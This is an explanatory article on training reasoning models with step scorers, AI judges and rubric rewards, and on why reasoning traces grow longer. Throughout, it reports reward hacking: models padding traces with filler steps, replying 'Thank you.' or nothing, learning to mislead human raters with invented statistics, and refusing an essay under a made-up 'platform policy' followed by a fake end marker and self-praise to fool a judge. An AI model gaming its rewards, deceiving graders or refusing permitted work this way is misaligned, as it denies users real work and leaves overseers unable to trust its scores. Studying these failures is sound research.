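Choosing from a fixed pool tests a scorer less severely than training does, because the scorer's mistakes matter only if the pool happens to contain text that it overrates. In training, every update makes overrated text more common in the next batch of rollouts. Pan and colleagues describe the same difficulty in terms of coverage: as the solver changes, its traces move away from the scorer's training data, and the scorer has to extrapolate.

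### Step labels without people

Human labels at this scale are expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with sampling. The researchers defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. To measure this, they cut a solution off after the step, had a model finish it several times, and checked the final answers. The "soft" label is the share of those answers that are right, and the "hard" label is 1 if any of them is right and 0 otherwise.

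Suppose a model working on 27 + 15 writes three steps, and software continues from each of them four times.

| Step | Right endings | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "7 and 5 make 12." | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 1 |
| "20 and 10 make 40." | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| "40 and 12 make 52. Answer: 52." | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 |

The second step is false, but its hard label is 1 because one continuation corrected the error and reached the right answer. Sampling more continuations makes this kind of mislabeling more likely. If a model recovers from a bad step 10% of the time, the step has a 34% chance of getting a hard label of 1 with four continuations and a 57% chance with eight. The *Math-Shepherd* experiments showed this effect on 160 steps that the team labeled by hand. The hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and became less accurate with more, while the soft labels kept getting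 closer to the human labels.

The team trained a step scorer on hard labels and then used it to reward the solver after every step. Mistral-7B rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. When an outcome scorer provided the reward instead, the model reached 81.8% and 31.3%, so grading the steps added about two points. The experiment did not test rewards from a plain answer matcher, which would have been the more useful comparison for a developer with an answer key.

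In PRM800K, a person judges whether each step follows, whereas these labels are continuation counts, which only measure whether a step helps this particular model get the right answer. They can therefore miss the same errors that answer checking misses, and a valid but difficult argument may score badly.

### Rewarding the change instead of the level

In the example above, the false second step has a soft label of 0.25. If training adds up the soft labels, that step gets a positive reward even though it cut the chance of success from 0.75 to 0.25. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) proposed rewarding each step by how much it changes the chance of success. If that chance was 0.5 before the model wrote anything, the three steps get +0.25, −0.5 and −0.25.

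Setlur and colleagues measure progress with a different model from the solver, which they call a prover. They point out that using the solver's own success rate would add nothing to outcome reward, which on average already favours the steps that raise that rate. The reward for a step combines the solver's chance of success after that step with a multiple of the change in the prover's success rate.

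The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong, because a step barely changes the success rate of a prover that nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds. One way to build a prover of adjustable strength is to give the solver K attempts and keep the best. Say a good step raises the solver's success rate from 0.1 to 0.3. With four attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from 0.34 to 0.76, about twice the original gain. With 32 attempts, it rises from 0.97 to nearly 1, a gain of only about 0.03. When the team used progress scores to guide a search through possible solutions, four attempts worked better than two or 32.

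In reinforcement learning on MATH with Google's Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, progress rewards gave accuracy more than 7 points higher than outcome reward alone and needed about a sixth as many samples to match it. The best prover for both models was the 2-billion-parameter one, even though the solvers soon overtook it. Progress rewards also improved pass@k. With 64 or more attempts, the small model trained on outcome reward did worse than it had before reinforcement learning, the same decline that Yue and colleagues found. The one trained on progress rewards did better at every number of attempts up to 128 and solved many more of the problems that the starting model had failed in 256 attempts. A likely reason is that a useful step can earn credit even in a rollout that fails, so the solver keeps exploring approaches that outcome reward would have suppressed.

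None of this was meant to make the steps correct. Setlur and colleagues argue against grading steps for mathematical correctness because a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps to reach an answer. They measured the accuracy of final answers but did not measure errors in the traces.

### How training exploits a step scorer

When Setlur and colleagues rewarded a strong prover's success rate instead of the change in that rate, the solver learned to exploit the reward by doing nothing but rephrasing the question. A strong prover can still solve the problem after a paraphrase, so every paraphrase scores well.

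Padding is a more general problem. If each step gets a positive score and training adds the scores up, then more steps mean more reward, even when the scorer rates the extra steps as poor. Five good steps at 0.9 add up to 4.5. A hundred empty steps at 0.15 add another 15, far more than the single point for a right answer.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) observed this in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on MATH with a reward for the right answer plus the summed scores from a step scorer built with the automatic labels of *Math-Shepherd*. The model did worse than one trained on right answers alone, and its traces grew much longer, with many more steps. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it began with ordinary steps that scored above 0.9 ("Understand pattern", "Find known numbers"), then continued with steps of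 a single word or an emoji. The step "nothing" scored 0.13, and the scores for the whole trace added up to 146.

Gao and colleagues tried two fixes that limit the total reward a trace can receive. The first, clipping, subtracts a threshold from every step's score and sets any positive result to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, a good step scored 0.9 gets a reward of 0 and a filler step scored 0.15 gets −0.35, so padding can't raise the total. The second uses the difference between neighbouring steps' scores as the reward. Most terms then cancel in the sum, so the total no longer grows with the number of steps. Both fixes stabilized training on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

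A similar problem can arise outside mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to write critiques, with a process reward based on how closely they resemble critiques written by people. When the reward counted how many of the human points the model covered, the model produced far too many critiques. A more balanced measure worked at first, but late in training the model began to repeat identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

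### Scoring a trace by its worst step

A single false step makes a proof bad even if every other step is good, which suggests scoring a solution by its lowest step score instead of the total. Developers already did this when they used scorers to choose among finished solutions. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) applied the rule to training with a method called PURE.

Under PURE, the worst step and every step before it receive the worst step's score, and the steps after it receive zero. Suppose a scorer gives four steps +0.8, +0.8, −0.5 and +0.6, where the third step is wrong. If each step is credited with its own score plus all later ones, as in ordinary summation, the credits are +1.7, +0.9, +0.1 and +0.6. The wrong step comes out slightly positive because a good-looking step follows it. PURE's credits are −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0. Ten more steps at +0.6 would add 6 to every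 credit under summation and change nothing under PURE. (In practice, PURE uses a weighted sum that leans heavily towards the lowest score, which gives nearly the same result.)

Cheng and colleagues trained a scorer on PRM800K and compared the two rules on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With summation, training collapsed at update 25, and by update 80 average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. The scorer tended to rate opening remarks about how to approach a problem higher than the calculations that followed, so the model learned to discuss problems without solving them, rather than simply to pad its answers. With the worst-step rule, training stayed stable for over 200 updates and average accuracy reached 49.3%.

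The worst-step rule delayed exploitation but did not end it. Around update 270, the scorer's rewards went up while the share of right answers dropped sharply, and the team saw this in every run that relied on step scores alone. The model had learned to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the scorer rating each step from only the text so far, so its rating cannot reflect that no solution follows. The worst-step rule may encourage this exploit, since a reply with one harmless step has no bad step in it, whereas a real ten-step attempt at a hard problem probably has one.

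Adding a small amount of answer checking helped most. The team gave reference answers for about 800 of its 8,000 training problems and used step scores on all of them. Training was then about as stable as with answer checking alone. But answer checking did not always keep training stable. When the team doubled the weight of the step scores in a run on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, the model began to write long, repetitive responses that still ended in the right answer. The verifier gave these responses full scores, and training collapsed within five updates.

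### Was DeepSeek right to drop step scorers?

DeepSeek tried step scorers early in the development of DeepSeek-R1 and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes the company's reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned step scorer also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in DeepSeek's words, and developers then need to keep retraining it.

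Later work supports much of this. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing step scorers typically fail to generalize to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and that they do worse than language models prompted to criticize a solution step by step. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists several studies of reward hacking in which models padded their traces with correct but needless steps, or cut them to almost nothing, without getting more answers right.

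But in the PURE experiments, step scores alone did about as well as answer checking alone, and combining them did better on all three models. So "inevitably" is too strong if it means that step scores can't be useful.

| Model | Before training | Answer checking | Step scores | Step scores and some answer checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
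| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Runs with step scores also needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems. This speed is probably a better argument for step scores than final accuracy, where the differences are fragile. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, nearly all of the 5-point lead over answer checking comes from one small benchmark, AMC23, where the combined method scored 82.5% and answer checking scored 60.0%. The average lead on the other four benchmarks is less than a point. Cheng and colleagues also reported each run's best checkpoint, which favors a method that peaks and then collapses. All three models are from the Qwen family, whose scores have risen even under random rewards.

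Much recent work keeps step grades but adds more reliable checks. *VeriGate* uses a verifier to control when step-level supervision applies, because models trained directly on a step scorer's output can exploit its systematic errors. Posterior-GRPO, a method for code that the 2025 survey describes, makes the reward for reasoning depend on the result of running the program. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) drops the learned scorer. The model's steps are calls to predefined operations with declared input and output types, and a program checks whether each step respects them. This check is much harder to exploit than a neural network, but it works only where the developer can specify the steps in advance, which DeepSeek found hard in general reasoning.

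*PRO-Step* (2026) applies step grading to answering questions from retrieved documents. Each step combines reasoning with a search, so the scorer has to judge both whether the step follows and whether the retrieved passages support it. The scorer writes out its reasons before giving a mark, which makes it similar to a language model acting as a judge.

### When people grade under time pressure

If learned scorers are easy to fool, people could do the grading instead. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), tested how reliable human judgment is. This is a different team from the Wen and colleagues who proposed CoT-Pass@K. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward usually comes from a reward model trained on human verdicts.

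The team used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model was given a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question, chose between two answers, and argued for its choice. One run used a reward model trained on people's general preferences between chatbot responses, and another used one trained on verdicts about this kind of argument. In the programming task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote code and earned a reward if the code passed the two easiest unit tests. That rule stood in for human raters, who in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

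People then judged work the models produced before and after training, without knowing which was which. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question. For the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run the code. No one graded under a time limit to produce the training rewards.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after |
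|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Raters approved of more outputs after training, but the models' correctness barely improved. One of the error rates in the reading task is above 50%, which is worse than guessing between the two answers. The last column counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its figures aren't due to the trained model facing harder questions.

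The result came mainly from what the training rewarded, not from careless raters. Readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of individual raters, depending on the setting. When the team trained on true correctness instead, the models did become more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

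The trained models had become better at appearing correct. In the reading task, they invented statistics or picked quotations that favoured a wrong answer, and they stopped contradicting themselves halfway through an argument. Their faulty programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters gave up following the code and relied on tests. Some of those programs passed every test a rater wrote but failed most of the official ones. The training made errors harder to find, which counts against the hope that human approval will make reasoning easier to check.

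These were small models by today's standards, and raters gave one verdict on each finished answer or program. The labelers who built PRM800K worked under much better conditions because they knew the right answer and had to find the first bad step. Wen, Zhong and colleagues suggest that raters who give more detailed feedback might be harder to fool, but they did not test this.

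## Can an AI judge grade reasoning well enough to train on?

An AI judge can grade proofs well enough to train a model to gold-medal standard in mathematics contests. Training on a judge's scores has also improved models in open-ended subjects such as medicine. But if training goes on long enough, the model often learns to get higher scores from the judge without writing better responses. A rising score from the training judge is therefore weak evidence of improvement, and a second AI judge is not always a reliable check on the first.

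### Four ways to judge

An answer matcher compares a model's output with a reference answer, but many tasks have no single correct answer. Two correct proofs of the same theorem may have almost no lines in common, and a good explanation or piece of medical advice can take many forms. A formal proof checker helps only if the model writes in a formal language, and people cannot grade the millions of rollouts that a run like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's produces. Developers therefore use a language model as the judge.

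The simplest judge gives each response a single score, for example from 1 to 10. This requires reading each response only once. But if every rollout for a question gets an 8, that question provides no training signal for GRPO.

Other judges compare two responses and pick the better one. The reward for a rollout is then the share of the group's other rollouts that it beats. This separates rollouts that would get the same score if graded individually, but it takes many comparisons, since eight rollouts make 28 pairs and sixteen make 120. The order of the two responses can also affect the judge's choice, a weakness that Pan and colleagues list as position bias.

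A judge can also write a critique before it gives a score, which amounts to a reasoning trace of its own.

The fourth form is a rubric, a checklist of criteria with a weight for each. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

One training question in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because rapid correction is risky. Four of the grading criteria are applying the formula (weight 1.0), recommending about 150 (1.0), explaining why the first dose is only partial (0.7) and noting that the acidosis is severe (0.3). A response that applies the formula, notes the severity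 and recommends the full 780 would score 1.3 out of 3.0 on these criteria, or 0.43, even though its advice could harm the patient.

### How DeepSeek trained a proof grader

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to grade proofs using both a critique and a short general rubric, then used its grades as the reward for a model that writes proofs. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0.

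To train the grader, the team collected 17,503 contest problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to mark a sample. The grader wrote a critique and a mark for each proof, and its reward was 1 minus how far its mark was from the mathematicians' mark. If it gave 1 to a proof the mathematicians had marked 0.5, its reward was 0.5.

The grader could earn this reward in full by giving a bad proof the right mark, even if the fault it reported didn't exist. To fix this, the team added a second grader that read the critique and checked whether the reported faults existed and justified the mark. They trained it on marks that mathematicians had given to critiques. They then multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's mark, so inventing a fault lowered the reward even when the overall mark was right.

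With this change, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the marks were just as accurate. This comparison is the nearest thing to an ablation of the second grader, but it doesn't independently confirm that invented faults became rarer, because the second grader produced both quality scores as well as part of the reward.

#### A reward for admitting mistakes

When the team asked the proof writer to assess its own work, it tended to claim success even where the grader easily found flaws. So the team made the self-assessment part of the reward:

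reward = 0.76 × mark for the proof + 0.24 × mark for the self-assessment

The mark for the self-assessment depends on how close the writer's own mark is to the grader's and whether the faults the writer reports are real. If the written assessment is otherwise perfect, the rewards are as follows.

| Grader's mark for the proof | Writer's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
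| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Admitting a flaw earns a higher reward than denying it, and fixing it earns a higher reward still. But the formula measures honesty by how well the writer's assessment agrees with the grader's. If the writer reports an error that the grader missed, it scores at most 0.88, when it could have scored 1 by claiming the proof was perfect.

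The reward applies only to the proof and self-assessment in the final response, so it can make the finished argument more rigorous without making the preceding reasoning trace more orderly.

#### Labels without mathematicians

As the writer improved, its remaining errors became harder to spot and the grader needed new training examples, so the team automated the marking. For each new proof, the grader wrote many independent critiques, and several runs of the second grader voted on whether each reported fault was real. If the votes confirmed enough of the critiques with the lowest mark, the proof received that mark. If they confirmed no faults, it received a 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts.

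This procedure entirely replaced human marking in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments. Repeated grading helps most with errors the grader detects only occasionally. If it detects a flaw 10% of the time, there is about a 97% chance that at least one of 32 independent critiques will identify it. A flaw the grader never detects gets a mark of 1 however many critiques it writes, and the next grader is then trained to accept it.

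#### Who marked the results?

The contest results are the strongest evidence because mathematicians marked them. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also solved four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human entrant. These scores took a lot of computation. For each problem, the model began with 64 proofs, graded each one 64 times, and refined the best for up to 16 rounds.

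Other results came from DeepSeek's own grader, which scored the model above GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five branches of a set of 91 in-house problems, with no refinement. On problems shortlisted for the 2024 Olympiad, the model's proofs also scored higher after it revised them in response to its own assessments. These comparisons are less convincing because a model trained to satisfy a grader has an advantage when the same grader marks the test.

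The contest scores reflect the whole system, including the search, so we can't tell from them how much the second grader or the self-assessment reward contributed. But the self-assessments seem informative, because when the model didn't fully solve a contest problem, it usually identified the real faults in its proof.

By late 2026, AI had moved well beyond contest problems. Its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture has a Lean version, so readers don't have to rely on an AI judge to know that the proof is correct.

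### Rubrics outside mathematics

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, about 20,000 science questions. Stronger models wrote a rubric for each question using a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini judged 16 rollouts per question. In the best variant, the judge saw the rubric but gave one overall score instead of adding up weights. Compared with training on a single score without a rubric, this method did up to 31% better in relative terms on HealthBench, a test built from medical conversations, and 7% better on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

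The smaller gain, on GPQA-Diamond, is more trustworthy because that benchmark has an answer key. The HealthBench scores came from GPT-4o-mini, which was also the training judge, although it applied rubrics that physicians had written.

A further experiment trained on part of HealthBench and tested on 1,000 held-out conversations.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
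| Single score | 23.9% |
| Single score, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Adding either a reference answer or a rubric to the single-score method raised it by about 8 points, and adding both raised it by 12. So the judge needs information about what a good answer contains, and a checklist is only one way to supply it.

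#### Judging with a copy of the model

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction without a stronger model as judge. Instead, a frozen copy of Qwen3-4B compared the rollouts in pairs. The idea is that a model can often recognize a better story than it usually writes. Training began with one criterion and added another every 100 steps. The newest criterion carried half the weight and the older ones shared the rest, so with three criteria the weights were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

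Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. This is good independent evidence because no AI judge was involved. On a fiction benchmark judged by GPT-5.2, the trained model beat its starting point in 73.9% of comparisons, against 57.5% for a model trained with the method of Gunjal and colleagues. On HealthBench, the trained model improved on its starting point by 14.6%, against 8.3% for the model trained with Gunjal's method. These tests did not examine the reasoning behind the responses.

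A judge that is a copy of the model can drift if developers update it along with the model. A change that makes the model write in a certain style may also make the judge rate that style more highly, and no outside standard corrects either of them. Freezing the judge prevents this drift, but the model can then learn the judge's weaknesses. When Motwani and colleagues trained on one criterion for 200 steps, scores on that criterion kept rising, but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then fell, so they changed the criteria often. They also report that standard self-improvement methods level off or collapse within 50 to 250 steps, whereas theirs was still improving after 1,000.

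DeepSeek instead kept retraining its grader on newly checked labels, although the writer and grader in each round were both trained from the same earlier model.

### Full marks for an empty answer

An AI judge that has been given the correct answer can still accept a response that contains no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this when a training run collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The model's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, often just an opening such as "Thought process:" or "Solution", but the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept rewarding them.

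The team then tested ten such responses, including a blank space and a colon, on five sets of reasoning questions. Each judge received the question, the reference answer and the empty response, and marked the response correct or incorrect. The table also gives each judge's agreement with people on ordinary responses, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Empty responses accepted, average | Worst case |
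|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 160,000 graded responses | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, plus 20,000 near-empty responses marked wrong | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people nearly as well as GPT-4o did, but it accepted empty responses over four times as often. Ordinary test sets contain honest attempts to answer, so they don't show how a judge treats the strange text that a model can learn to produce in training. Both judges are old models by late 2026, and newer ones may be harder to fool in this way.

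The last three rows show that most of the improvement on Qwen2.5-7B came from ordinary training as a grader. The 20,000 near-empty examples, which Zhao and colleagues present as the remedy, also helped, but less. Asking the judge to reason first and then taking a majority of five verdicts was unreliable, lowering the average for Qwen2.5-72B to 50.9% but raising it for Qwen2.5-7B to 40.4%. Hiding the question from the judge almost eliminated the problem for the larger model on mathematics, but helped much less on general reasoning questions, where a judge may need the question to understand the answer.

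### Style, self-praise and length

Most biases in a judge are harder to isolate than a bias toward empty responses, because style and quality often go together. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) solved this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding the bias themselves. They trained Qwen3-4B on a judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 for one feature, such as certain words, a fixed format, a blessing, or praise of the response itself.

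The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. On health questions, it took 68 steps to exploit the bonus for blessings and 460 to exploit the one for self-praise. Features that already tended to appear in good responses spread sooner, probably because rewarding those responses also rewarded the features. Training without a bonus raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The experiment shows how much damage a known bias can do, but it doesn't measure how common such biases are in ordinary judges.

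Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for exploitation without adding any bias. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked each criterion that the training judge had newly credited.

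Under the weak judge, the share of new credits that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Typical errors were crediting responses that met only half of a two-part criterion or merely mentioned the right topic. Under the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise over training.

This result matters for *Rubrics as Rewards*, which used GPT-4o-mini both to grade answers during training and to score them on HealthBench. Some of the paper's gains were probably real, since training with the weak judge also improved HealthBench scores at first in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. But later in training, the model lost a quarter of that improvement while the weak judge's scores kept rising.

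Problems remained even with a better judge. When the panel members had the medical rubrics, they preferred the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

The weighting of the rubrics probably explains this. About 90% of the weight rewarded a response for including something, and less than 9% depended on its being correct or leaving something out. The model could raise its score by adding facts, warnings and headings, and its responses became longer and contained more false claims. Penalties are hard to design because it's hard to list in advance every way an answer can go wrong. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the criteria about mistakes to avoid left their HealthBench score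 unchanged at 37.2%. They suspect that the models writing the rubrics had not anticipated the mistakes that mattered.

### A second judge can fall for the same trick

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that a stronger judge that played no part in training can fail badly as a check on an unreliable training judge. The team used GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges reasoned before scoring, and others scored immediately.

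Models trained with the immediate judges followed the usual pattern, in which scores from the training judge rose while scores from GPT-OSS-120B eventually fell. Neither a larger judge nor a rubric prevented this. With the reasoning judges, scores from GPT-OSS-120B rose too, so the training appeared to have worked.

When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, a trained Llama-3.1-8B refused, citing a "platform policy" it had made up. It then wrote a fake end-of-response marker, followed by a note praising the refusal as correct. The team found the same strategy in more than 100 responses it inspected, and rewriting the instructions for GPT-OSS-120B did not stop the strategy from working.

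The weakness that training exploited also appeared in a judge from outside the experiment. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compared responses in pairs, the small model scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A judge can therefore share the training judge's weakness even if it is a different model and uses a different format. Human readers or questions with known answers are a much better check.

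The reasoning judges learned from GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning as well as its scores. When Liu and colleagues left that reasoning out of the judges' training, the models trained with those judges no longer scored well when GPT-OSS-120B graded them. Learning to copy GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning may have given the judges its blind spots, although the experiment doesn't establish this.

### Making a judge harder to exploit

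One remedy is to change what the judge rewards from step to step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ignored a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. They ignored the same criteria for all rollouts of a question so that the scores stayed comparable. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked progress on different questions.

On science questions with an 8-billion-parameter model, Claude's scores late in training averaged 57.4% when half the criteria were randomly ignored and 50.4% with the full rubric. The two runs had peaked at 69.8% and 67.5%, respectively. Random omission therefore slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and ending the full-rubric run at its peak would have produced a better model than either run had late in training.

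Deciding when to stop training requires a signal other than the training judge's score. Mahmoud and colleagues propose one that needs no second judge. They have the model write responses with the rubric in view, then measure the probability it assigns to those responses with the rubric hidden. Once that probability stops rising, the model has probably stopped learning what the rubric requires. In all four of their main runs, the probability peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked. The panel consists of three AI judges, so the signal could miss an exploit that fools all of them.

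Developers can also look for a particular exploit. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a check for responses that merely claim to be correct. Software flags the claims, and a judge grades the responses again, with instructions to ignore the claims and quote supporting text for each criterion it credits. Wang and colleagues gave an AI agent the training logs and asked it to find when exploitation began. The agent's best version was off by an average of 20 steps across six runs, while simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. But each run had a single deliberately added bias, which is easier to find than several unknown ones.

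When some questions have answer keys, developers can combine the two kinds of reward. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study in which using verifiers for closed questions and rubrics for open ones worked better than using either reward alone.

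## Why do reasoning traces grow longer during training?

Traces grow partly because hard problems take more steps to solve, and partly because common training algorithms penalize long wrong answers less than short ones. Habits a model learns from hard questions also carry over to easy ones. How much each cause contributes depends on the model, the training questions and the details of the algorithm.

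An older cause is a reward that favors length. Singhal and colleagues studied this problem in 2023 in reward models trained on human verdicts, and the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues tested had it too. *λ-GRPO* (2025) summarizes this line of research as showing that much of the reward gained in RLHF came from longer responses rather than better ones, and that reward models and preference data often favor length. Such a reward can't explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces grew, because an answer matcher gives the same reward to a short right answer and a long one.

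### More steps for harder problems

Guo and colleagues took the growth in trace length as a sign of better problem solving. In a passage quoted in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), they describe the model as using its extra tokens "to explore and improve its problem-solving strategies".

Later results in *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (2026) fit this reading. A model learned to turn written optimization problems into code, with a reward that depended on the result of solving them. As accuracy rose, the reasoning before the code got longer, while the code stayed about the same length. The extra tokens may have gone into understanding the problem, but the evidence is only a correlation between reasoning length and accuracy.

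*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) offers a more informative comparison because the model and the algorithm stayed the same. When the team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads both images and text on a mix of questions about charts, diagrams and science, its responses became shorter. When they added 17,000 contest mathematics problems, its responses became longer, which they attribute to the more complex reasoning those problems need. But harder problems also produce more wrong answers, so an algorithm that gives long wrong answers a smaller penalty could also lengthen responses.

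Traces sometimes get shorter during training. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, this happened with two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters. Many of their early rollouts were repetitive, and some ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. *CodeReasoner* (2025) describes a similar decline in a model trained to reason about code, where the length limit initially cut off about 35% of responses. A rollout that never reaches an answer earns no reward, so a model that starts with overlong responses can gain reward by shortening them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), ordinary GRPO shrank responses almost to nothing because the model learned to answer questions about sound without reasoning first.

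### Dividing by length

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, but it then averages over the tokens in that rollout. The weight on each token is therefore

weight per token = advantage / number of tokens in the rollout

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu and colleagues showed that dividing by rollout length favors long wrong answers. A wrong rollout with an advantage of −1 gets a penalty of 0.001 per token if it has 1,000 tokens, but only 0.00025 per token if it has 4,000. Training therefore suppresses short wrong answers more strongly than long ones, and those that remain tend to be longer. Among right answers, training favors shorter ones, because an advantage of +1 gives each token 0.001 in a 1,000-token rollout and only 0.00025 in a 4,000-token one.

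The team found the same division in five popular open-source implementations of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that GRPO simplified, although PPO's formula does not include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from the first stage of model training, where the division does no harm because every block of text has the same length.

Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") fixes this by dividing each response's loss by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of by the response's length. A token in a long wrong answer then gets the same penalty as a token in a short one. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, because that division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or wrong.

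Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from MATH. Traces grew under both algorithms as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, traces kept growing under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited their growth. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter without reducing accuracy. Trace lengths differed in a similar way when they trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

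So in these runs, the algorithm explains the late growth better than the early growth. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, because Dr. GRPO changes two things at once. Dr. GRPO also makes the updates noisier, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026).

The bias is also unlikely to explain all of the growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers. Liu and colleagues gave 500 MATH questions to that model and to its base model. The average wrong answer grew about eightfold with training, from 1,039 to 8,206 characters. Right answers grew by about the same factor, from 621 to 4,965 characters, even though the division by length should have favored shorter ones. Some of that growth probably comes from hard questions that only the trained model could answer.

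### Training on problems the model never solves

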